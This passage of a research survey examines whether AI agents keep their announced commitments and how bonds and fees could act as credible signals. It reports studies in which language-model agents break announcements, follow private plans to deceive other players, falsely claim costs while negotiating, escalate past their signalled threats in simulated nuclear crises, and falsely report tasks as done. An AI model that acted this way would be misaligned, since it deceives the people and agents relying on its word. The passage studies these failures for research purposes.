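DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems lack the transparency this needs. Agents would have to prove that their published code controls them, and the code could reveal the secret. One proposal is to put copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other and report only what their devices allow. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) apply a similar approach to an inventor who fears that an investor will steal an idea. AI agents negotiate inside sealed hardware, which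 deletes everything if they don't reach a deal.

The agents also have to recognize a safe place to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models act for an inventor and scored how much they revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average scores were:

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
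| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and the hardware check passed | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the hardware check failed | 0.09 |

On average, a bare claim of security raised disclosure far more than adding proof did, but models differed widely. A passed check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. The checks were simulated, and a model might have had other reasons to hold back. Still, letting ordinary software check the certificate and control what the agent can reveal would be safer than leaving the judgement to the model.

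Verified disclosure can replace a costly signal when the dispute is about something an outsider can confirm, such as a signed delivery contract or audited accounts. It is less useful for proving resolve, because hardware can certify that a program contains the figure $8,000 as the value of the prize, but not that the principal would give up $8,000 to get it.

### A fee or a bond for a computing slot

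Two agents want the same block of time on a computing cluster. One holds a provisional booking, and the other can contest it. If neither gives way, they go to arbitration, which costs the holder $2,000 and the rival $3,000. Each has an even chance of winning. The slot's value to each principal is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. This is the earlier worked example scaled up to $10,000, so a non-refundable fee of $2,400 or a bond of at least $1,500 is enough to rule out bluffing.

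A holder that intends to fight prefers the bond because it never expects to lose it. If the slot is worth $7,000 to the holder, it can expect $4,800 with the bond and $2,400 with the fee. The rival prefers the fee because fewer holders are willing to pay it, which leaves the rival with $2,240 on average instead of $860 with the bond.

The cluster's operator has to consider everyone. Under the fee, 24 per cent of disputes go to arbitration, compared with 36 per cent under the bond, but the fee takes an average of $1,440 from the holder. If at least 29 per cent of that money is put to good use, such as paying for more machines, the fee gives the larger total benefit. If all of it is wasted, as with burned computation, the bond is better unless each arbitration costs outsiders more than $3,500. That could happen if the cluster stands idle while the arbitrator decides.

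Refunds weaken both the fee and the bond. If the holder's principal secretly gets half of the fee back, the real cost is $1,200. As long as the rival still believes the signal, any holder that values the slot above $2,000 then gains by paying, and a quarter of those that pay are bluffing. If two thirds of a $1,500 bond is refunded, the remaining $500 penalty barely reduces the number of arbitrations.

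The bond is easier to set than the fee when nobody knows the exact cost of arbitration. If arbitration costs the holder $2,500 instead of $2,000, the fee has to rise to $3,000 and the bond to $1,875. An operator could ask for a $2,000 bond from the start at little expense to honest holders, whereas every holder that signals would pay any margin added to the fee. However, an agent that concedes by mistake would lose all of the extra bond.

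The fee is the safer choice when no independent party can hold a bond, when a sham fight is hard to tell from a real one, or when a fight would do serious damage. A holder that pays the fee can still concede if it learns that the rival is determined. If the rival can also post a bond, the two commitments may conflict, and neither agent will be able to give way.

If the holder can prove what the slot is worth to it without revealing anything harmful, its average payoff rises from $1,440 with the fee to $2,880, because it no longer has to pay. The rival's average payoff is unchanged, and arbitration is no more frequent. The holder would average more with the bond, $3,240, so an operator that wants holders to use disclosure may have to stop accepting bonds.

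## Testing whether artificial agents keep to what they signal

The figures for the computing slot assume that an agent works out its payoffs and acts on them. An agent built on a language model might keep its word out of habit, break it by mistake, or threaten something it can't do. Researchers have begun to measure this in games, mostly with announcements that agents can make or break without penalty.

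### Comparing the word with the deed

The basic method is to record what an agent announces, record separately what it then does, and compare the two. We learn most from the comparison when the agent would gain by breaking its word. Suppose three players have five tokens each and can contribute them to a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. Each token a player contributes brings that player only half a token back. A player that has announced a contribution of four tokens therefore gains two by contributing nothing, provided the others do as they announced. If it had announced zero, it would lose nothing by keeping its word, so doing so would not be evidence of its honesty.

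Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on this game, called Public Goods, and five others. Each game lasted one round and had three to five players. The researchers assigned the announcements. In the prompt, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. The other players existed only as numbers in the prompt. This setup let the researchers test every distinct combination of announcements and give each model the same temptations.

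On average, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their announcements. An agent that ignored its announcements and simply took the most profitable action would break about 67 per cent, because it would still match them by chance half the time in the three games with two options and about one time in six in the three games with six options. The average model was therefore not far from ignoring its announcements.

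| Model | Announcements broken, all games | Announcements broken, three-player Public Goods | Broken announcements that the model's reasoning never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 83% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 50% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 41% | 42% |
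| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 83% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% | 59% |

In Public Goods, an agent that never contributes, whatever it has announced, departs from its announcements 83 per cent of the time. Four models had this rate, while Qwen3-30B always did what it had announced.

Breaking an announcement can be harmless or even helpful. In a fishing game, for example, three players lose everything if they catch more than nine fish between them. If a model has announced two fish and the others have announced four each, it can keep the total to nine by catching only one. Models broke their word 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. Some of the deviations are hard to explain as self-interest. In a three-player game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, Claude Sonnet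 4.5 always did the opposite of what it had announced, and half of those switches brought it no gain.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-5.1, to classify the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. Half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, and another 4 per cent mentioned it but did not acknowledge any change. About 30 per cent described the change in neutral terms, and 16 per cent either called it something like a broken promise or reasoned about it strategically. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking is unreflective. That conclusion fits GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano best, because across the other seven models only 42 per cent of the explanations failed to acknowledge the change.

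What a model leaves out of its reasoning is also weak evidence here, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning". Some of the broken promises may be mistakes. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's reasoning supports keeping its promise to catch no fish, but the recorded action is to catch five.

### What an assigned announcement can show

Assigned announcements test whether telling an agent that it has made a statement affects what it does. For most of these models, the effect was small. But the prompt also included an instruction to make a strategic decision to maximize their outcome, and it gave no reason to value consistency. A model that followed those instructions would treat the announcement as irrelevant unless it expected someone to react to it, which was impossible in a single round.

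The design can't show whether a model would have made the promise itself, or whether it would make a false one to mislead. Shi and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would also break their own. That is plausible, but an agent might treat an assigned promise as less binding than its own, or it might choose promises it intends to keep.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its action after seeing everyone's announcements. It then saw all the results and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

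Each model's record depended heavily on the game. When all five players ran on the same model, the lowest and highest rates of broken announcements were:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (fishing game) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

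In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so players rarely benefit from misleading others about their own effort. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each gets 3 points if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 3.8 points, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

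Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan, which the agent then followed. This is stronger evidence of deliberate deception than the one-shot games gave. However, the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The plan is also only text the model produced and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's broken announcements differed from its plan.

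Two groups of agents can break their word equally often but behave in opposite ways, which a study would miss if it reported only the rate of broken announcements. GPT-5.2's agents nearly always ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points each. Llama's agents, which broke their word as often, announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost 3.

### Models that disagree about whether an announcement binds

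Repetition made some agents more truthful. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first but 10 per cent or fewer by the end. But GPT-5.2 kept breaking at least 90 per cent of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, and the share it broke in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10 per cent to more than 30.

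Since the others could see an agent's record, a false announcement could now damage the agent's reputation. But the agents may have stopped lying simply because nobody believed them any more. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still did not cooperate, and their earnings stayed at 2 points throughout.

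Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to act as if the others' announcements were commitments. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish about half the time while the others ordered the expensive one. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama averaged 0.82. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. The gaps were much smaller in the other games.

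A platform that hosts agents from several companies therefore can't rely on them to agree about what an announcement means. It could state in its rules whether announcements are binding, but Shi and colleagues haven't tested whether such instructions would help and leave that to later work.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

The games above test promises about ordinary choices. Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises, described earlier, come closer to a dispute over resolve. Each turn, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash declared an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could differ. The signal matched the action about 70 per cent of the time overall, with rates of 72 to 75 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Gemini.

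The opponents noticed the difference. They rated the recent signals of Claude and GPT-5.2 as highly credible about half the time, compared with 21 per cent for Gemini. But an average can hide when a sender is reliable. Claude's record depended on how aggressive the move was:

| Level of escalation | Did what it signalled | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
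| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude was mostly truthful when little was at stake. Once a crisis approached the use of nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had said it would. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and some of Claude's written reasoning supports that view.

Doing more than was threatened is a different problem from bluffing. Claude would almost never have forfeited a bond against backing down at the middle and high levels, because it hardly ever did less than it had threatened. To restrain such a sender, the penalty would have to apply when it does more than it announced.

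GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other two models, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, an agent that keeps to its signals in an open-ended test may not do so when time is running out.

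The models never used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting line, in 6.9 per cent of turns. If an agent never gives way, a penalty for backing down cannot change its behaviour. But the scenarios may have encouraged the models not to concede, because some included warnings that retreat would invite further challenges.

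Payne's evidence that mutual credibility speeds up conflict is thin, because it comes from three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude that treated each other's threats as credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also treated each other as credible, but played forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, crossed the nuclear threshold on the first turn.

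### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

An agent can also promise something it is unable to do, which isn't the same as bluffing. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that says it will remind the user tomorrow, even though it won't run again until the user writes. Someone who knows what tools the chatbot has can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the chatbot makes it.

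Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders, callbacks and later deliveries. The models had no tools and no description of their situation, so the only honest responses were to decline, suggest another way or ask a question. Four small open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) made an empty promise or falsely reported the task as done in 45.9 per cent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, although it also judged the responses.

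Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures on impossible requests. It made no difference when the model had a scheduling tool, because the remaining failure there was promising a reminder without calling the tool. Every model sometimes did this, including GPT-6.1 Sol. Having a separate program check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones removed more failures.

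Penalties are a poor remedy for promises that an agent is unable to keep. If the agent doesn't know it lacks a necessary tool, a penalty can't deter it from making the promise, and its principal would lose the bond without having tried to deceive anyone. A rival should find out whether an agent has the authority and the means to file an arbitration case before asking whether it would.

### Agents that choose to bind themselves

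These studies show that many models give little weight to a costless announcement when breaking it would raise their payoff. The theory predicts this for any sender that pursues its own payoff, so the results are a reason to consider adding a cost, but they can't show that adding one would work. As *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out, a rule designed to restrain a rational opponent may not influence a language model whose behaviour depends on its prompt.

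A few experiments have let agents make real commitments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, and each move used up a chip of the right colour. Each player began with plenty of chips in one colour and none in the other, so they often needed each other's help. In one version, a player could promise to use its own chips for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing enforced the promise.

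Players failed to honour 32 per cent of these payments on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B, which comes from the model family with the best record in the one-shot games, so a good record in one game is a poor guide to behaviour in another. These failures may include cases where a player had run out of chips and could not pay, as well as cases where it chose not to.

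The players could negotiate a contract before the game began. In the most effective version, a program transferred the chips automatically, and a player that lacked the chips it owed scored zero. The models accepted contracts of some kind 86 per cent of the time. With the automatic version, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. When the contract was left in ordinary language and another model interpreted it during the game, the figure was 46 per cent. Players with such a contract made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, apparently because they treated the contract as already covering those trades.

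This is good evidence that models will accept binding terms and can benefit from them, but weaker evidence about signaling. Both players could see the board, so accepting a contract revealed no hidden resolve, and the program made breaking the agreement impossible instead of penalizing it. Where one player could finish alone, contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. If the stronger player bound itself only when it expected to gain, it would have asked for something in return.

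*CoopEval* (2026) also lets agents design contracts and then vote on which to adopt. It requires agreement because, according to the theory it cites, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't secure cooperation if each commits to side payments on its own.

A market experiment comes closest to testing a tied-hands signal. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Only the seller knew whether a product was of high or low quality. The seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a good one. In some markets, the seller could back its claim with a warrant by placing $8 in escrow. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the $8 if the claim was false.

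A seller that lied under a warrant would therefore make $6 if nobody challenged the claim and lose $2 if somebody did. Lying pays less than an honest high-quality sale once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Sellers could still lie without a warrant, but buyers could see that the warrant was missing.

When warrants were available, the average number of counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0, or from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. Buyers and sellers both did better. This suggests that the risk of losing a stake can change what artificial agents do, at least when they are instructed to pursue profit and losing the stake reduces it.

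The result rests on only five runs of each market, all with one older model. The totals also don't show whether honest sellers attached warrants more often than dishonest ones, as a separating equilibrium requires. In further runs, where sellers could talk to each other and faced financial pressure, counterfeit sales fell below 10 even without warrants. This drop was bigger than the one warrants produced, which shows how sensitive the agents were to other features of the market. When the pressure came from a price war, warrants made little difference, with 8.0 counterfeit sales compared with 9.8.

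Most of the models in these studies are no longer current, so the exact rates may not apply to agents in use now. Researchers can repeat the methods with any model.

### A test of the cost itself

To find out whether a cost works as a signal, researchers would need to keep the dispute the same and change only what the agent pays. The computing slot gives precise predictions. Take a holder to which the slot is worth $2,000. Arbitration costs it $2,000 and gives it an even chance of winning, so going to arbitration is worth −$1,000. Once the rival has contested the booking, the holder's payoffs are:

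| Signal already sent | Concede | Go to arbitration | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free threat | $0 | −$1,000 | concede |
| Bond of $500 | −$500 | −$1,000 | concede |
| Bond of $1,500 | −$1,500 | −$1,000 | go to arbitration |
| Fee of $1,500 | −$1,500 | −$2,500 | concede |

An agent that understands the bond should change its choice when the bond passes $1,000. If it concedes however large the bond is, the penalty isn't affecting its choice, perhaps because its instructions cover only the price of the slot. If it goes to arbitration after paying the fee but not after a free threat, it is treating money it has already lost as a reason to fight, so a fee would also tie its hands.

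A second stage should let the agent decide whether to send the signal, and should vary the slot's value between disputes. If the rival responds as the theory predicts, holders should post the $1,500 bond whenever the slot is worth more than $1,000 to them, but pay a $2,400 fee only when it is worth more than $4,000. Researchers should repeat both stages with differently worded instructions and with a deadline, since either can change what a model does. They should also confirm that the agent can file for arbitration, because an agent that can't will concede whatever the size of the bond, and its threats will look like bluffs.

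## Testing whether artificial agents tell costly signals from cheap ones

A bond keeps a dispute over a computing slot out of arbitration only if the rival's agent understands what the bond means. If the agent treats it like any other threat, the holder has tied its hands without gaining anything, and the dispute goes to arbitration anyway.

A rival that gives way to a bond may have worked out that the holder would lose more by conceding than by going to arbitration. Or it may give way to anything called a bond without considering the cost, in which case a bluffer could get the same result with a bond of $10. To tell which, a researcher has to change the size or timing of the cost and see whether the rival's response changes too.

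Existing studies of language models cover parts of this problem. Some test how models respond to unverified claims from a party with private information, and others test how they respond to messages and contracts when no party has private information.

### Claims that cost nothing

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents running on the same model haggle over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so a deal could always benefit both. Each game lasted up to six rounds. Both sides sent a message and a price in each round, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In half the games, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range its opponent's could fall in.

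Lying carried no penalty. Another model, which could see both limits, scored the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as the neutral point. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, close to the score for claims that are misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents were slightly trusting, yet they got the better deal:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Uninformed buyer's share of the gains | Uninformed seller's credulity | Uninformed seller's share of the gains |
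|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

In theory, the informed side should get most of the gains, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agents conceded too much to their opponents' opening prices. The credulity scores therefore did not predict well who would lose money. Ratings and choices also diverged in Quek's laboratory, so a good test of artificial receivers should record both. Because each model played against itself, a good result for the receiver may only mean that the sender bargained badly.

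A false claim can also influence an agent's estimates without benefiting the agent that made it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a negotiation in which the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4 and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. Neither knew the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning but replied that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer then reasoned that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused again, and both got nothing.

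Erdogan and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the claim persuaded the buyer or that the seller meant to deceive. The buyer might have offered 26 anyway. The seller also gained nothing from the claim, because it turned down a price that would have given it 3.6.

In some games in their main experiments, the researchers gave both agents the exact cost and value. This works like a perfectly credible signal, because neither agent has to decide whether to believe the other. In other games, they revealed only that a profitable deal existed. They scored each outcome from 0 for no deal to 100 for an even split. When two different models bargained over a small gain, the exact figures raised the average score for all six pairings, by between 8 and 78 points. When the possible gain was large, the exact figures lowered the average score for the three pairings that included GPT-5.1, by 13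 to 28 points.

In auctions, knowing the exact values led sellers to ask for more and, with most models, buyers to offer less. Claude Opus 5.5's agents realized 95 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked, but 64 per cent when they knew every value. Agents can therefore believe accurate information and still fail to agree, because they use it to demand better terms.

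### Free messages and binding contracts

Costless messages can have a large effect on what models do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of agents, run on four small open-weight models, play ten-round games with two possible actions. In half of the pairs, each agent sent a non-binding sentence before every round. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Agents that exchanged messages also earned more on average, because they settled more often on an action that paid both well.

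Most of the drop came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which without messages had switched actions more than 90 per cent of the time. For Gemma and Falcon, the drops were 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. An agent might also switch less often because its prompt contains more text, whether or not it believes its partner. Lorè and colleagues therefore replayed decisions with unrelated text in place of the partner's message, and with the agent's own words attributed to the partner.

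In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used a similar control with messages that had no agreed meaning. Agents exchanged lists of ten numbers before choosing an action. Their choices depended on the numbers when the other agent had generated them. In single-round games, random numbers that the researchers inserted in the same format had no such effect. The effect on cooperation varied by model. A study of costly signals therefore needs to measure how each model responds to free messages before attributing any effect to cost.

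*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both non-binding messages and binding contracts. The models tested advised decision-makers in high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister choosing whether to limit autonomous weapons. In one version, the prompt added that the other party had sent a message stating what it intended to do. In another, that party had signed a binding legal agreement to do so, with "significant penalties" for breaking it.

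The contracts increased the share of cases in which both sides chose the best action for the pair by only 3 percentage points, compared with 31 points for advice from a trusted mediator. However, results for the game of Chicken suggest that the models did take the contracts into account. In Chicken, each side does best by pressing ahead while the other gives way, but both suffer a disaster if both press ahead. Both sides pressed ahead in 6 per cent of cases with no added text, 26 per cent with the message and 38 per cent with the contract.

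These crashes make sense if the models believed what they read. In most of these scenarios, the added text told each side that the other would take the safe action, but it did not bind the side reading it. A self-interested agent that believes its opponent will give way should press ahead. The contract had a larger effect than the message, which suggests that the models found the contract more credible.

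The prompt never stated the size of the penalty, so the models could not tell whether the other party would still gain by breaking the contract. They may have reacted to the words "binding legal agreement" or to the independent monitoring that the contract also mentioned. Neither side had private information, so the contract could not reveal a hidden type.

### Adjusting to the size of a cost

Delay can be a costly signal in bargaining because a party that turns down an offer loses something by waiting. Its refusal may therefore show that it can't accept the terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine models with an equilibrium in which the parties learn about each other from their offers.

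A buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and total price of an order. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was high (80 units) or low (40 units). The seller thought each equally likely. A low-demand buyer wants to prove that demand is low to pay less, and a high-demand buyer may gain by imitating it. The seller can respond by screening, which means offering terms that only one type of buyer would accept.

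The agents nearly always reached agreement, but in the main experiment they took an average of 2.98 rounds instead of the predicted 1.25. When buyers made the first offer, they asked for an average of 77.8 units if demand was high and 41.6 if it was low, so their offers revealed the level of demand. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost halfway between those two amounts, instead of terms that would separate high-demand buyers from low-demand ones.

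The buyers' imitation also failed to follow the incentives. A language model that classified the agents' reasoning found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8 per cent, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand ones at a rate of 1.3 per cent, which fits the theory. But high-demand buyers imitated least when they had the most to lose from waiting, which is when they should imitate most under the theory. They seem to have known the tactic without working out when it would benefit them.

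The agents responded to the stated cost of delay in the right direction, but less than half as strongly as they would have in equilibrium. Liang and Xu told both sides how much value each would lose per round. In equilibrium, the buyer would receive about 13 per cent of the gains when it lost much more from waiting than the seller did, and about 91 per cent when the seller lost much more. Buyers played by the models received 40 and 71 per cent.

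### A test for receivers

The computing slot provides a test with exact predictions. The tested agent plays the rival, which must decide whether to contest the holder's booking. It should first show that it can tell a profit from a loss. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. If a model that makes this mistake failed the test, the result would not show whether it had misread the signal or miscalculated.

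The test then has six steps:

1. Fix the private values. Before the games begin, draw the slot's value to each side from $0 to $10,000, and use the same pairs of values in every arm of the experiment. Let a simple program play the holder at first, so that the signals mean what the theory says they mean.

2. Run four arms, with no signal, a free threat, a non-refundable fee and a forfeitable bond. Tell the rival the holder's possible payoffs, but not how much the slot is worth to the holder. Keep the wording the same except for the sentence about the cost, and add a control with unrelated text in place of the threat.

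3. Vary the size of the fee and the bond. Include amounts that are too small to deter bluffers and a bond that is larger than necessary.

4. Ask the rival how likely the holder is to go to arbitration if contested, and only then let it decide. As with human receivers, leave out the question in half of the games.

5. Check that the rival knows when the cost falls due. Use the holder from the earlier test of senders, which values the slot at $2,000, and ask what it will do if contested. It will concede after a $1,500 fee but go to arbitration after a $1,500 bond. Ask these questions in separate sessions so that they don't teach the agent how to play.

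6. Replace the program with another agent, and find out whether its signals still separate resolved holders from bluffers.

If both sides follow the theory, the results should match the table below. The second and third columns apply to a rival that has seen the signal.

| Signal | Chance that the holder would fight | Rival should contest if the slot is worth more than | Disputes that go to arbitration |
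|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a free threat | 60% | $2,571 | 45% |
| Fee of $720 | 75% | $3,600 | 38% |
| Fee of $2,400 | 100% | $6,000 | 24% |
| Bond of $500 | 76% | $3,700 | 44% |
| Bond of $1,000 | 89% | $4,900 | 41% |
| Bond of $1,500 | 100% | $6,000 | 36% |
| Bond of $3,000 | 100% | $6,000 | 36% |

The $720 fee has more than one equilibrium, and the row is based on the one in which the program pays the fee whenever the slot is worth more than $2,000. The rival needs to be told this rule or see enough past disputes to infer it. If it sees past disputes, its answers show only that it can learn from a record, so researchers should first test it on the other signals without a record.

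The bond rows are the most useful for telling understanding from belief. A rival that understands the bond should become more certain that the holder will fight as the amount rises to $1,500, but no more certain above that, because every holder that posts $1,500 will fight. If the rival's estimate is well below 100 per cent at $1,500 and keeps rising at $3,000, it is probably responding to the size of the payment itself.

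Arbitration rates alone may not reveal that an agent cannot tell signals apart at all. Suppose the rival believes every free threat. It then contests only if the slot is worth more than $6,000 to it, and 24 per cent of disputes go to arbitration. The same rate is predicted for a $2,400 fee, but 40 per cent of the free threats are bluffs.

The gap between 24 and 36 per cent also does not show that the rival can tell a fee from a bond. The rival should respond to both in the same way, and the rates differ only because more holders post the bond. Researchers should therefore report the rival's estimates and decisions separately after each signal and after silence.

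With about 225 independent games in each arm, a test has 80 per cent power to tell 24 from 36 per cent, so it would detect a real difference of that size as significant four times out of five. The same power requires about 80 games in each arm to tell 24 from 45 per cent, and about 510 to tell 36 from 45 per cent.

A smaller experiment can concentrate on rivals whose decision should change when they see a convincing signal, since with random values only about a third of rivals should change theirs. A rival that values the slot at $4,000 should contest if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 80 per cent. It should therefore contest after a free threat and give way after a $2,400 fee or a $1,500 bond.

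### How to read a failure

Several mistakes can lead to the same arbitration rate, so each needs its own check:

| Failure | What the results look like | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffers pay | Holders that value the slot at less than $4,000 pay the $2,400 fee | Check that unspent money counts in the holder's goal, and that nobody refunds the fee |
| Receivers ignore the signal | Their estimates and decisions are the same in every arm | Ask what a holder with a known value would do after a fee and after a bond |
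| Receivers believe everything | Their estimates after a free threat are well above 60% | Show them a record of free threats that includes bluffs |
| The word "binding" sways receivers | Their estimates rise after a "binding" threat with no penalty | Describe a real penalty without using the word |
| Holders lock themselves in by mistake | Holders that value the slot at less than $1,000 post a $3,000 bond, then fight | Before they post it, ask what they will do if contested |

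When bluffers pay the fee, the problem is the sender or the size of the fee, and the receiver is right to become less trusting. Researchers should compare the receiver's estimates with how often the holders who pay actually fight, rather than with the benchmark's 100 per cent.

Ignoring a bond leads to more arbitration than ignoring a fee. If the rival behaves as though it had seen no signal, 45 per cent of disputes go to arbitration in the fee arm, the same as without a signal, compared with 67 per cent in the arm with a $1,500 bond. The rate is higher with the bond because it has committed many holders that would otherwise have conceded. A platform should therefore test whether its agents recognize bonds before it allows anyone to post them.

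A rival may also understand the signal but fail to act on it. If it says that a fight is certain and still contests a slot worth $4,000 to it, it has failed to turn its estimate into the right decision. This can happen with capable models. Erdogan and colleagues found 13 negotiations in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price, and in 11 of them it had recommended rejecting the price in its written reasoning.

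Researchers can test the effect of the word "binding" by comparing four threats, with and without the word and with and without a real penalty. They need to be careful with synonyms, such as "commitment" in the formal version of Cobben and colleagues' free message, where the other party confirms its "commitment" although nothing enforces it. If this message raises a receiver's estimate as much as a $1,500 bond does, the receiver is responding to the language.

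The benchmark includes some lock-in, because posting a bond is profitable on average for any holder that values the slot above $1,000. But a holder that values the slot at $600 loses $320 on average by posting a $3,000 bond, so posting one is a mistake. If the holder said beforehand that it would concede when contested, it probably overlooked how the bond would change its own choice.

### Remembered games and repeated runs

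A model may give the right answer because the game appeared in its training data. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify which of six standard games a scenario represented, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were right at least 95 per cent of the time. Signaling games are also common in textbooks, so a model may have learned that costly signals are credible without being able to work out when they are.

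Changing the names and the story only partly helps, because a capable model can still recognize the structure. Including cases where the textbook answer is wrong works better. In the earlier example of the $100 prize, B gains by burning $10 only if it would concede, so a receiver should take the burned money as a sign of weakness. An agent that treats it as proof of resolve has probably memorized the textbook answer without working out B's incentives.

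How the game is presented also affects the results. When Cobben and colleagues replaced their Prisoner's Dilemma stories with a bare table of payoffs, the rate of mutual cooperation fell by an average of 47 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 98 per cent to zero. A receiver that passes the test with a table of payoffs may therefore fail it in an ordinary business negotiation. Researchers should run both versions and give more weight to the one closer to the agent's real work.

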